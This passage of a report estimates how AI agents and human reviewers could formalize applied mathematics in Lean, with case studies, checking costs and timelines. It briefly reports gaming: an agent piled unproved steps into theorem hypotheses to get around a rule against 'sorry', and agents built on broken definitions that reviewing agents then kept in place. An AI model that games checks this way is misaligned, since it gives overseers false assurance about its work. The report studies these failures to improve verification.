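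The rule against new `sorry`s may also have encouraged agents to add hypotheses. An agent that cannot prove a step can leave a `sorry`, which the rule discourages, or assume the step as a hypothesis of the theorem, which the rule doesn't cover. Ilin (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, calls this "hypothesis creep". Ilin, one of Meek's co-authors, was formalizing a theorem about plasma with Claude when he found that the theorem had acquired 42 hypotheses in four days, most of them facts that the agent should have proved. He told the agent repeatedly that a `sorry` was better than an unnecessary hypothesis, and the finished theorem has 12 hypotheses, all with a physical meaning.

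Missing background probably accounts for part of the 24 points, but these data can't show how much. Running one system on both books with the same budget and reviewers would settle the question, and would be cheap at these prices.

### Plasma, quantum computing and differential equations

Applied projects that had more human help, or more of their background in Mathlib, have gone better.

Ilin's theorem shows that, under certain smoothness conditions, the particles in a steady-state charged plasma have the same bell-shaped distribution of velocities everywhere, with no electric field and a constant magnetic field. Google's Gemini DeepThink wrote the informal proof, Claude wrote all the Lean code, and an automatic prover, Aristotle, proved 111 of the smaller lemmas and showed that 28 others were false. The project took 10 days in March 2026 and came to 10,445 lines, about half of them definitions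 and background that Mathlib lacked. Ilin paid $200 for a subscription and estimates that the tokens would have cost $6,300 at list price. He wrote no code and spent about 50 hours supervising.

At least one mistake remained after those 50 hours. After Ilin announced the result, Sébastien Gouëzel, who helps maintain Mathlib, noticed that one symbol in the theorem required the functions to be analytic. This is much stronger than the intended condition, that they have derivatives of every order. The symbol was in the only line Gouëzel had checked. The mistake was easy to fix, but the plasma theorem had compiled for days with the wrong meaning.

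Formalizing quantum computing has needed the least supervision. In *MerLean*, Ren, Li and Qi (2026) gave an automatic system three quantum computing papers, one of them unpublished so that the model could not have seen it in training. In under 42 hours, the system turned 114 statements into about 41,300 lines of Lean, averaging 22 minutes a statement. People reviewed the new definitions and assumptions only at the end. In one paper, 9.1% of the statements rely on standard results that the system assumed as axioms because Mathlib doesn't have them. Ren and colleagues point out that quantum computing rests mainly on linear algebra and functional analysis, which Mathlib covers well. Their project therefore shows that agents can formalize applied research quickly when the background mathematics has already been formalized, which doesn't help much with stochastic control.

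Partial differential equations are a harder case, because until recently Lean had almost nothing on them. In *Formalization of De Giorgi–Nash–Moser Theory in Lean*, Armstrong and Kempe (2026) formalized a central result of the field from the 1950s and 1960s. It applies, for example, to the steady temperature in a block of material whose conductivity may jump from point to point but stays between two positive limits. The temperature still varies continuously inside the block. If it is positive throughout a ball and the lower limit is 1, its highest value in the inner half of the ball is at most e^(C√Λ) times its lowest, where Λ is the upper limit and C depends only on the dimension. Every constant in the formal version has an explicit formula.

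Armstrong and Kempe first needed a theory of Sobolev spaces, which contain functions too rough to have ordinary derivatives. That library alone is about 20,000 lines long. They relied heavily on language models but wrote detailed blueprints, stepped in whenever the work stalled, and checked the final statements themselves. They don't report how long it took.

The library partly fills one of the gaps in the table of twelve fields. It covers only steady states in the interior of a ball, while engineers usually want to know what happens over time and at the edges. The library is also useful to others. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports that its code includes De Giorgi material adapted from another project.

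Research papers on related equations have begun to appear with their proofs already formalized. For *Homogenization at a polynomial scale in high contrast* (2026), AI agents wrote the formal proofs under the authors' close supervision. The authors list where the formal version is narrower, such as where it treats cubes instead of general regions. These restrictions resemble the ones in the numerical analysis project, but readers can find them without an audit. *Coarse ellipticity and De Giorgi-Nash-Moser theory in the optimal range* (2026) followed a month later, using newer AI models.

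### Stochastic calculus and control

The insulin pump with random meals needs stochastic calculus, and the formalization of that field advanced quickly in 2026. In *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (2026), Coelho published what he believes is the first formal construction of the Itô integral and the first formal proof of Itô's formula, in about 7,900 lines. That version of the formula covered only functions with bounded derivatives. By November, he reports in *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026), he had removed that restriction and proved that stochastic differential equations have unique solutions under the usual textbook hypothesis. The library had grown to 158,000 lines, about 106,000 of them added in at most five months. That is roughly two thirds of Mathlib's pace, with one main author who had AI assistance and adapted some code from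 other projects.

These theorems still don't cover the pump, because its equations contain the product X·G, which violates the hypothesis that Coelho's existence theorem needs. A safety certificate for the pump would be a function of both G and X, but the library's general two-variable Itô formula is one of 20 entries that Coelho marks as proving less than their names suggest. He labels each of the library's 804 results according to whether it proves what its name suggests, and notes what the formal version leaves out. His review also found a convergence theorem whose hypothesis could never be true. Lean had accepted it because anything follows from an impossible assumption.

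Control theory in Lean is at an earlier stage. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, present a library with Lyapunov's theorem, LaSalle's invariance principle and the small-gain theorem. The small-gain theorem shows that two stable systems connected in a feedback loop stay stable if the product of their gains is below 1. Their version of Lyapunov's theorem doesn't require the motion to be continuous, so it also covers hybrid systems such as a pump that switches its rate. But Mathlib has no theorem that solutions of a differential equation exist for all time. According to Doll and Shames, a complete proof in Lean that a fixed point of a differential equation is stable isn't possible without one. A proof about the pump needs the same theorem to show that the glucose level never goes to infinity. Doll and Shames don't mention using AI, and they don't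 report how many hours or lines of code the library took.

| Project | Formal lines | Time | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma, Ilin | 10,445 | 10 days | about 50 hours of supervision, no code |
| Quantum computing, Ren and colleagues | about 41,300 | under 42 hours | review at the end |
| Elliptic equations, Armstrong and Kempe | more than 20,000 | not reported | blueprints and close supervision |
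| Stochastic calculus and finance, Coelho | 158,000 | at most five months for the last 106,000 | one main author, with AI assistance |
| Control theory, Doll and Shames | not reported | not reported | two authors, no AI use reported |

Physicists have been trying the same methods. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) used coding assistants to formalize the simplest quantum field theory in four dimensions, and later releases proved or avoided the first version's assumptions. *AxQM* (2026) applies autonomous formalization to a standard quantum computing textbook. Its survey of earlier work includes attempts to formalize control theory, numerical analysis and the flow of power through a grid.

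Of these authors, only Ilin is cited here with a figure for human hours. At 1,760 working hours a year, his 50 hours are about 0.003 person-years per thousand lines. Bernstein's longest proof took about 0.009 and seL4, with its tools and libraries, 0.10. The comparison slightly favors Ilin's project, because the 50 hours don't include Gouëzel's time, and Ilin says that an undetected error in another definition can't be ruled out without a thorough expert audit.

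## How much human work remains once machines write the proofs?

Ilin spent about 50 hours supervising a formalization without writing any of its Lean code, and he still missed a mistake in the main theorem. Lean's kernel checks only that a proof establishes its formal statement. People still have to choose the definitions, check that the statements match the source, merge the results into one library and maintain that library as Lean changes. AI systems have sped up these tasks much less than they have sped up proof writing.

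Suppose AI systems do a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The effort that remains, as a share of the original, is

(1 − p) + p/s

By Amdahl's law, if proof writing is 80% of the effort and machines make it 50 times faster, the remaining effort is 0.2 + 0.016, or about 22% of the original, so the whole project goes about 4.6 times faster. Even instant proofs would only raise the speedup to 5, because people would still have to do the other 20% of the work.

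| Share sped up (p) | Effort left at s = 50 | Overall speedup at s = 50 | Speedup if proofs took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 22% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 7% | 14 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 3% | 34 | 100 |

The value of s, 50, is close to the factor by which the agents beat a hypothetical team of 15 people on the combinatorics textbook. The value of p, 0.8, is an assumption. No project seems to have published a full account of its human hours, but several have published enough to test whether the remaining fifth is plausible.

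### Checking the statements

One of the few published timings comes from *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can write programs and prove them correct. Thakur and colleagues wrote formal specifications by hand for 161 small programming problems. A typical problem is to decide whether a list reads the same in both directions and has a sum of at most w. Each specification took an average of 25 minutes to write and another 15 for a colleague to review, though some of the harder ones took over an hour.

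At 15 minutes each, a person could review the 340 targets of the combinatorics textbook in 85 hours. That is 0.3% of the 15 person-years that formalizing the book by hand would take at Wiedijk's rate, and 1 to 2% of the time it would take at the faster rate that Avigad and Harrison gave for experts. On these numbers, p would be close to 1 and checking would take hardly any time by comparison.

But 15 minutes was not enough. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents audit the same 161 specifications and found arguable errors in 80. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. The specifications often allowed too much, for example by letting a program do anything on inputs outside the intended range. If careful people get half of such simple specifications wrong, they will probably do no better in 15 minutes with a theorem about stochastic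 equations.

Some projects have put off the check altogether. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library of research papers in economics and computation, a field that studies topics such as auctions and recommender systems. By July 2026 the library covered 24 papers, 20 of them completely, in 986,391 lines. Two of the papers took well over 100,000 lines each. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does the formalizing, and Garg has not written any of the Lean.

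A reviewer only has to read one short file per paper, which contains just the definitions and theorem statements. A web page shows each formal statement beside the original, with a translation back into ordinary mathematics, and a person who can read Lean marks whether the formal statement matches the original. Garg says people have used this page only "sparsely", so for most of the library an AI system has judged the statements to be right.

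The delay comes from a shortage of experts who can check the papers, not from a lack of money. Garg estimates that the tokens for the first 13 papers, and about five more in progress, would have cost $16,416 at list price, or about $900 a paper. At $100,000 a person-year, an expert who spent two days checking a paper would cost about the same. But few economists or engineers know Lean. Garg quotes the library's definition of Thompson sampling, a method that chooses among options by drawing at random from one's current beliefs about them, and admits being unable to tell whether the definition is right.

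*From Lecture Notes to Lean* describes a fuller check, used in a project on a probability textbook. An AI agent first proposes Lean statements and proofs for a passage of the book. Lean then checks that the files compile without `sorry` or unapproved axioms. A separate reviewer, who cannot change the files, matches each hypothesis and conclusion in the textbook statement to its counterpart in the Lean version. The reviewer looks for common mismatches, such as a Lean theorem that proves only a special case, or one that shows a value exists when the book gives the value. The reviewer also reads the supporting lemmas, because an agent can move the hard part of a proof into a lemma's assumptions.

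If a review fails because of a gap in a proof, the agent can repair it. A mismatch between the Lean statement and the textbook may require redesigning the statement, and the textbook's author has to settle any suspected error in the book. A favourable review is no longer valid if somebody changes the source passage, the Lean statement or a library definition that it uses. The book has 81 definitions and 127 theorems, so one careless change to a basic definition could force people to repeat much of the checking.

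The definition of variance shows why formal statements need close checking. Lean requires every function to return a value, so Mathlib assigns 0 to an integral that doesn't exist. An early formal version of the textbook's variance compiled but omitted the book's requirement that the mean exist. The project fixed its definition by requiring the relevant integrals to exist. The same mistake could affect a safety proof. If a failure's expected loss were infinite, Lean would record it as 0, and a formal statement that the expected loss is at most 5 would be true.

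### Choosing the definitions

A bad definition does more damage than a bad theorem, because it affects everything built on it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents formalized a logic textbook with help from experts. One early mistake involved a rule for proving statements about all x.

In the textbook, you may conclude that every x has a property once you have proved it for an arbitrary y, provided two conditions hold. The variable y must not appear anywhere else in the conclusion, and putting y in place of x must not change what the formula means. The agents left out both conditions. Without the first, you can start from the trivially true "if y is even, then y is even" and conclude "if y is even, then every number is even". Lean accepted the rule because it is a definition, and Lean doesn't check whether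 definitions are sensible.

The first condition comes at the end of a long definition in the book, which is probably why the agents missed it. The automatic checks didn't catch the mistake either, and it surfaced only when an agent repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the rule was wrong. An expert can trace such failures back to the definition and correct it, and the agents then redo the proofs that depend on it. Feng and colleagues report that when nobody steps in, later agents build workarounds on the faulty definition, and someone eventually has to throw out the whole chain.

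Feng and colleagues' experts spent about six person-months on the textbook. They dealt with more than 600 issues and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. The formalization covers 341 items from the textbook in about 85,000 lines. It is incomplete. Feng and colleagues report proving 86% of the theorems and lemmas, but elsewhere they count full machine-checked proofs for only 81 of 145.

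Six person-months is about 880 working hours, or 2.6 hours per item, about ten times the 15 minutes that reviewers spent on a CLEVER specification. The comparison is rough because the 880 hours also include rewriting and decisions about style. But 2.6 hours may be the better estimate of the time per item for a library, where the definitions have to be right as well as the theorems.

It also allows a test of the assumed 0.8. If a 500-page textbook takes experts the same half person-year, that is 3% of the 15 person-years at Wiedijk's rate and 11 to 22% of the 2.3 to 4.5 person-years at Avigad and Harrison's rate. A human share of one fifth is near the pessimistic end for producing a textbook, but it also has to cover merging and upkeep, which the logic project's hours don't include.

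In the combinatorics project, Gloeckle and colleagues tried to do without experts and deliberately did not study the proofs. The agents had trouble with definitions. Those working on different chapters defined the same data type, a kind of list of numbers called an N-partition, three times. The definitions were mathematically equivalent, so the remedy was to write a fourth, shared version and move the files over to it. Two files were moved. The agents left the third, which had about 8,000 lines of its own supporting material, unchanged and proved that its definition was equivalent to the shared one.

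The other case was worse because the definitions disagreed. The Bender–Knuth involution acts on a grid of whole numbers whose rows never decrease and whose columns strictly increase. For a chosen k, it swaps the number of k's with the number of (k + 1)'s, but it must leave unchanged any pair in which a k sits directly above a k + 1. The textbook defines it over five pages, with worked examples and drawings. The agents wrote different definitions for two chapters. The first ignored the pairs and changed every entry it was allowed to. The second accounted for the pairs but changed entries from the wrong end of the row.

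Agents kept proving lemmas that happened to hold for a broken version of a definition. When a lemma was false, they left comments and counterexamples, but none found a way to fix the definition. Gloeckle and colleagues interrupted the run a few times and started separate agents to investigate what was blocking the remaining targets. The agents still proved every target with very little human input, but 18% of the project's statements were judged different from the book's in the later audit. Human hours were low partly because some checking was not done.

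Applied mathematics will have more of these choices. Research groups define barrier functions in slightly different, reasonable ways. If one agent formalizes the chapter on pumps with one definition and another agent formalizes the chapter on power grids with a different one, the theorems won't combine until somebody picks one definition or proves a theorem relating the two.

### Merging and upkeep

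Mathlib relies on people to avoid duplicate definitions. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026), a dedicated group of Lean users decides which definitions go into the library and how to write them. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, told the magazine that many of these decisions have no single correct answer, so some people will be unhappy. Changing a definition later can break every proof that used the old one. A handful of people work on the library full time, and it has received more than $10 million in funding.

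Mathlib has few reviewers for the volume that AI systems can produce. Rothgang (2025) counted 53 in the slides *Growing mathlib*, including 26 maintainers who could accept contributions. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* listed just under 2,000 open contributions in September 2025, or about 75 for each maintainer, though some were waiting for their authors. At Mathlib's recent rate of growth, the 130,000 lines that agents wrote about combinatorics in one week would occupy its reviewers for about four months if they did nothing else.

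The Lean community's page *The mathlib review queue* shows how long submissions wait for review. On 13 May 2026, a 200-line file of basic facts about the exponential distribution, which engineers use to model waiting times, had been in review for 32 days. A 22-line addition on long-run averages in dynamical systems had been there for 77 days, and a proof of the pentagonal number theorem for 112. These were among the older entries on the page, so the typical wait is probably shorter. They are the sort of ordinary material that the applied fields lack.

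The Lean community allows contributors to use AI but asks them to disclose it and to vouch for every line. In March 2026, it judged that AI-written code fails "by a large margin" to meet Mathlib's standards, which call for results to be as general as possible and to fit the rest of the library. The community considers contributions from people who can't write Lean by hand to be worth less than the effort they take from maintainers. AI systems may have improved since March, but writing a contribution faster doesn't shorten the time a maintainer needs to review it.

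Much of the applied mathematics may not belong in Mathlib. According to Mathlib's contribution guide, contributors should consider whether a mathematics department would normally teach the topic and whether it interests the maintainers. Stochastic differential equations would pass, but the theory of hybrid systems might not. For topics that don't pass, the guide recommends a separate library that imports Mathlib. This avoids Mathlib's review queue, but the library's founders have to maintain it.

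Two Mathlib maintainers, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, have proposed a library for AI-written mathematics, called "merely true", that would need almost no human work. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, reproduces the proposal. The library would automatically accept any contribution from an approved account, as long as it compiled without `sorry` or new axioms. At each new version of Lean, the maintainers would update the library and delete every file that no longer compiled, leaving AI agents to repair and restore the deleted files. The blogger worries that large parts of the library would regularly disappear, and would rather keep the broken theorems with `sorry` in place of their proofs.

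Either arrangement would probably work for repairs. When a new version of Lean breaks a proof, the theorem usually stays the same, so Lean can check the new proof without human review. Neither arrangement helps with a wrong or duplicated definition, because a library that accepts everything that compiles would have accepted the faulty rule from the logic textbook. Garg expects doubts about intermediate definitions to keep AI-written libraries out of human-curated ones, and calls EconCSLib still a form of "AI Slop". A group led by Bei is taking the opposite approach in another library of the same name, where a Lean expert writes the main definitions and statements and a language model helps with the proofs. Garg would like to use that library's definitions in the future.

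### Can AI systems do the checking too?

If AI systems can write proofs, they might also be able to check statements, and p would rise towards 1. The best evidence for this is the CLEVER audit, in which Sosso and colleagues used agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent read the English description of a program, wrote its own formal specification, and tried to prove it equivalent to the benchmark's. When the proof failed, the agent had to explain why, because either specification could be wrong, or both could be defensible readings of the English.

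This method found far more errors than earlier checks. An automatic test that tries many inputs had flagged 18 of the 161 specifications, and the authors' own reviews had missed all 80 errors. Because the agents gave reasons or counterexamples, a person could judge each finding without repeating the search. A similar procedure would suit a textbook library. Two systems could formalize each definition separately, and people would check only the pairs the systems could not prove equivalent.

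The procedure misses an error if both systems misread the book in the same way, because their versions will agree. It also accepts a pair of useless specifications that no program could satisfy, because they are equivalent to each other. Garg raises the problem of shared misreadings for EconCSLib, where Codex writes the statements and other copies of Codex judge them. The checks on the numerical analysis textbook avoided this problem by using models from two companies, but the two methods disagreed on 27% of the statements.

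CLEVER's authors confirmed that the errors the agents reported were real, but the audit doesn't show how many errors the agents missed. Short programs with English descriptions and example outputs are also not much like a chapter on stochastic control. In the combinatorics project, Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the reviewing agents helped keep the broken Bender–Knuth definitions in place by insisting that no change undo existing work.

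A reviewer can't always determine which formal specification is right, because the English description may have more than one valid reading. In 13 of the 161 CLEVER problems, the description allowed a valid reading that differed from the benchmark's. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write up to four readings of each specification it had not yet matched, and it matched 9 of the 24 such problems with a sound benchmark specification. An insulin pump's specification could be just as ambiguous. A limit of 40 units a day might apply to each calendar day or to any 24-hour period, and a pump that enforces only the calendar-day limit could deliver almost 80 units around midnight. An agent can point out the ambiguity, but a doctor or regulator has to resolve it.

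AI reviewers could still save a lot of time. If they did half of the fifth of the work that people still do, at the same fiftyfold speed, p would rise to 0.9 and the overall speedup from 4.6 to 8.5. This seems a reasonable hope for a library, as long as people sample the results and correct the definitions that many theorems use. Garg thinks an AI judge may be insufficient for high-stakes uses, and a medical device is surely one of them. Somebody would have to read the device's final safety theorem and every definition behind it. One lemma in the first technical chapter of the logic textbook depends on 79 other Lean declarations. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take about 20 hours, and the CLEVER audit suggests it could take longer.

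## How long would filling the applied gap take?

A funded team with AI agents and six expert reviewers could probably fill the middle-case gap of 30 textbook equivalents in one to two years, for $3 million to $10 million. People writing every line would need about 350 person-years. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for the applied fields alone, so we calculated these totals from other people's rates, and some of the inputs are guesses.

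### Low, middle and high

| Input | Value | Explained under |
|---|---|---|
| Formalizing by hand | about 12 person-years per textbook equivalent | "How does the de Bruijn factor turn textbook pages into years of work?" |
| AI agents | $200 a page | "How far have AI systems cut the time and the cost?" |
| Success in an applied field | 31% of statements formalized correctly | "Do the gains hold in applied mathematics?" |
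| Checking by a person | 40 minutes a statement | "How much human work remains once machines write the proofs?" |

The 40 minutes is the 25 that Thakur and colleagues took to write a small specification by hand plus the 15 that a colleague took to review it. We estimate the number of statements from the combinatorics textbook that Gloeckle and colleagues formalized, which had 340 targets in about 500 pages.

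| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook equivalents | 12 | 30 | 48 |
| Pages | 4,800 | 12,000 | 19,200 |
| By hand, at Wiedijk's rate | 140 person-years | 350 person-years | 560 person-years |
| AI agents | $1.0 million | $2.4 million | $3.8 million |
| Statements to check | 3,300 | 8,200 | 13,100 |
| Checking each one once | 1.2 person-years | 3.1 person-years | 4.9 person-years |

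In the middle case, checking 8,200 statements at 40 minutes each takes about 5,400 hours, or 3.1 person-years. At $100,000 a person-year, agents and checkers together cost about $2.7 million, compared with $35 million for writing everything by hand. At Avigad and Harrison's faster rate, formalizing the 12,000 pages by hand would take 55 to 110 person-years and cost $5.5 million to $11 million, so the agents would be only two to four times cheaper.

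### If the applied fields go like numerical analysis

The table assumes that the agents formalize every statement correctly on the first try. But in the closest applied test, Meek and colleagues' agents wrote Lean versions of only 96 of the 175 statements in Butcher's book on numerical methods, and 55 of those passed the comparison with the book.

If a team retries every statement that failed and each round succeeds at the same rate, each statement takes 175/55, or about 3.2, attempts on average, and reviewers check 96/55, or about 1.7, Lean versions for each one they accept. In the middle case, this raises the agents' cost from $2.4 million to $7.6 million and the checking time from 3.1 to 5.4 person-years.

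Later rounds would probably succeed less often, because the remaining statements are harder. But agents can start a second attempt from the code of the first, and Meek and colleagues spent much less than $200 a page. We estimate that their tokens cost $5,000 to $6,500, or about $90 to $120 for each correct statement. At that price, 8,200 statements would cost less than $1 million. So $7.6 million is a cautious estimate, though the actual cost could be higher.

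### Three larger projects

Projects from the autumn of 2026 give a rough check on these estimates. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant one, a Lean library for numerical computing called VSCL. AI agents write its statements and proofs, and other agents compare the statements with the source. By 9 November it had 1.7 million lines and covered material from all 28 chapters of Nicholas Higham's reference work on rounding error, the first four chapters of two other textbooks, and small parts of two more.

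Fountoulakis and colleagues say that formalizing material from a single book takes months of sustained model use. They pay $1,200 a month for six subscriptions. At list price, one 13-hour run cost about $1,300, and a month at that pace would cost about $70,000. If a book takes two or three months, 30 books would cost $4.2 million to $6.3 million at list price, or around $100,000 by subscription if subscriptions stay this cheap. The list-price range falls between the $2.4 million and $7.6 million above.

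VSCL is also very long. It covers perhaps two books' worth of material, which would take about 200,000 lines at the combinatorics project's rate of 260 lines a page. If the books in the middle case each needed as many lines as VSCL's, the total would be about 25 million lines, more than ten times the size of Mathlib.

The second project is Claude's 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which used about six billion output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* prices those tokens at $300,000, using the list price of a comparable model. That figure excludes the cost of the text the agents read, which made up about $86,000 of the combinatorics project's $100,000 cost. If reading made up the same share of the Fermat proof's cost, the total would be about $2.1 million.

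Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize the same theorem, says the agents worked through thousands of pages of literature. If that means 3,000 pages, the agents formalized the equivalent of 7.5 textbooks in 11 days, at a cost of $100 to $700 a page.

The third project is the largest by page count. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that a startup's agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of roughly 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. That is 19 textbook equivalents, more than the whole low case. Algebraic geometry is far from control theory, but the project shows that one company can now formalize this much connected material.

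### From effort to dates

Suppose a team starts at a rate of r textbook equivalents a month, and the rate doubles every d months. After t months the team works at a rate of r·2^(t/d), and its total output so far is (r·d/ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1). Setting that total equal to the size of the gap, W, and solving for t gives

t = (d/ln 2) × ln(1 + W·ln 2/(r·d))

If the team starts at one textbook equivalent a month and doubles its rate every four months (r = 1, d = 4), the middle case of 30 textbook equivalents takes about 10.5 months. A gap of 60 takes about 14 months, because the team is producing about six a month by the time it has finished the first 30. At a constant rate of one a month, the two gaps would take 30 and 60 months.

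These values of r and d are only illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured the doubling time of formalization output. Fountoulakis and colleagues counted two loosely related quantities. New arXiv preprints about formalization rose from about 15 a month in early 2024 to about 160 in September 2026, doubling about every nine months. New GitHub repositories that mention Lean 4 or Mathlib rose from about 60 a month to almost 3,000, doubling every six months or slightly less. With d = 9, the middle case takes 15.5 months instead of 10.5.

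Neither count is a good measure of work in the applied fields. Only 140 of the 12,523 repositories that mention Lean 4 also mention floating point, rounding error or numerical analysis. A keyword search of Mathlib's roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas found 13 on numerical analysis. Part of the rise in repositories also comes from coding agents that create them. Unless somebody funds work on time-stepping methods, formalization could keep doubling for years without covering them.

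The starting rate is easier to compare with actual projects.

| Starting rate, textbook equivalents a month | Based on | Months for 30, with d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | VSCL, at two and a half months a book | 15 |
| 1 | the illustrative value | 10.5 |
| 1.7 | Meta's AutoformBot, at a week for 157 pages | 8 |
| 5.4 | the combinatorics textbook, at a week for 500 pages | 4 |
| 20 | Fermat's Last Theorem, if it covered 3,000 pages | 1.3 |

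These rates differ largely because some teams could afford to run more agents than others. A company that spent as heavily as Anthropic may have could produce 30 textbook equivalents in about six weeks, even if its agents never got any faster. So how long machines take to write the material depends mainly on budget.

Dependencies between books slow formalization down. In the combinatorics project, about 4,700 of the 30,000 agents stopped because unfinished work elsewhere blocked them, and those 4,700 used about a tenth of the tokens. Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The project succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which. But dependencies between proofs need not add much time, since agents can build on statements that are still unproved.

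Dependencies between definitions add more time. If the stochastic calculus book defines the integral wrongly, everything in the books on stochastic control and random switching may have to be redone, so it is safer for people to review each book before agents build on it. At 40 minutes a statement, one expert would need about 180 hours to check a 400-page book. Reviewing a chain of four books, such as integration, stochastic calculus, stochastic control and hybrid systems, would take about five months. At 2.6 hours a statement, the rate implied by Feng and colleagues' experts on the logic textbook, it would take 19 months. More reviewers per book would shorten both figures.

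### How long the checking takes

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed very little human checking for its size, because only one of its statements matters and an automatic comparison confirmed that this statement matches Mathlib's version. The same applies to the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that an Anthropic researcher announced in November. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts that proof at roughly 17 million lines. But a library has thousands of statements that matter, because people will look up each one and use it.

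The next table gives the checking time for the middle case, assuming six full-time reviewers who know both Lean and the mathematics. The number six is arbitrary.

| What people check | Checks | Time per check | Person-years | Six reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 3,200 | 40 minutes | 1.2 | 2 months |
| Every statement once | 8,200 | 40 minutes | 3.1 | 6 months |
| Every Lean version, at numerical analysis success rates | 14,200 | 40 minutes | 5.4 | 11 months |
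| Every statement, at the logic textbook's rate | 8,200 | 2.6 hours | 12 | 2 years |
| Every Lean version, at the logic textbook's rate | 14,200 | 2.6 hours | 21 | 3.5 years |

The first row assumes the same proportion of definitions as in the probability textbook described earlier, 81 out of 208 statements. Checking only definitions would often be enough for safety. If a library theorem has an unnecessary hypothesis, Lean will reject any safety proof that uses the theorem without proving that hypothesis, so an engineer would lose time but wouldn't get a false guarantee. A wrong definition is more dangerous because it can change the meaning of the final safety theorem.

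The last row probably overstates the work, because the logic experts' 2.6 hours already include correcting the agents' mistakes. The fourth row's estimate of about two years seems the most realistic for a library that engineers could use without rechecking it.

Output that doubles every four months also makes the reviewing uneven, because half of the 30 textbook equivalents arrive in the last three months. By the final month, the team would need about eight reviewers if each statement takes 40 minutes to review, or about 30 if each takes 2.6 hours. A team that couldn't hire reviewers that quickly would finish writing on schedule and then wait for the reviews.

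Sending the material through Mathlib would take much longer. At 260 lines a page, 12,000 pages come to about 3.1 million lines, or about eight years of growth at Mathlib's recent rate. The Next Web reports that the library had around 3,000 open contributions in September 2026, up from just under 2,000 a year earlier, and that it doesn't accept reviews by AI systems.

These totals exclude maintenance. *Fyan* (2026), which pairs people with AI agents, includes a library on the numerical analysis of differential equations with 20 units of linked theorems. Three of them no longer work with current versions of Lean and Mathlib. If the same proportion of the 30 textbook equivalents broke, agents would need to repair four or five of them with little human help. Compiling the library could be a bigger nuisance. Buzzard found that the Fermat proof takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib,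 although it is five to six times the size.

### Which input moves the answer most

Each row below changes one input in the middle case and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Range | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | 12 to 48 textbook equivalents | 6.5 to 13 |
| Doubling time | 3 to 9 months | 9 to 15.5 |
| Starting rate | 20 to 0.4 textbook equivalents a month | 1.3 to 15 |
| Checking, by six reviewers | definitions only, to every version at 2.6 hours | 2 to 42 |

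The amount of expert time spent on checking affects the finishing date the most, but it has the least evidence behind it, only 161 small programming problems and one logic textbook. The size of the gap took the most guesswork, but it affects the date less because faster output makes up for part of any increase. The cost and the amount of checking both grow in proportion to the number of pages.

The cost of the agents' work varies even more than the checking time, but it affects the completion date less. The middle case would cost about $140,000 if every applied field cost $17 per statement, as AutoformBot's real analysis did, and $25 million if every field cost $3,100 per statement, as its Lie groups course did. Even the higher figure is less than the $35 million it would cost to do the work by hand at Wiedijk's rate.

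Whether a subject is pure or applied doesn't predict very well how much it costs to formalize. The *Clawristotle* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists Ilin's plasma theorem and a theorem of algebraic geometry. The algebraic geometry theorem took 35 days and 5,061 lines, and cost about $15,000, about five times as much per line as the plasma theorem.

Two things could bring the price down. One is reusing results that are already in a library. Fountoulakis and colleagues gave an agent 60 statements from research papers to prove, with and without access to VSCL. Access cut token use by 39% on the 20 tasks where the library held one substantial result that helped, and by 57% on the 10 tasks where it held two or more. On the other 30, searching the library didn't help and increased token use by 10.5%. So the later books in a connected series should be cheaper than the earlier ones, but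 probably by half at most.

The other is cheaper models. Fountoulakis and colleagues also had two models formalize the opening sections of a probability textbook. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights are public, did it for $4.24, and GPT-6.1 Sol for an estimated $26.68. DeepSeek's model took two and a half times as long and left one claim unproved.

### Other published estimates

Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that all shared mathematics amounts to 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks, which would cost $100 million to $1 billion to formalize. The middle case is between 0.3% and 3% of that number of textbooks. The group considers its current price too high for scaling up by orders of magnitude, but thinks it could fall to between a third and a tenth of its current level. If it did, the agents' share of the middle case would cost between $240,000 and $800,000, less than checking it would cost at the logic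 textbook's rate.

The growth formula gives implausible results for a corpus of that size. With r = 1 and d = 4, it gives 43 months for 10,000 textbook equivalents. By then the team would be finishing about 1,700 a month, spending nearly $140 million a month, and would need thousands of reviewers. Steady doubling is a plausible assumption over ten or twelve months, but over several years the team would run out of money and experts before it finished.

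At 350 person-years, the applied gap is less than 0.2% of the lowest figure that *Formalizing all indexed mathematics as a benchmark for general reasoning* gives for all published papers.

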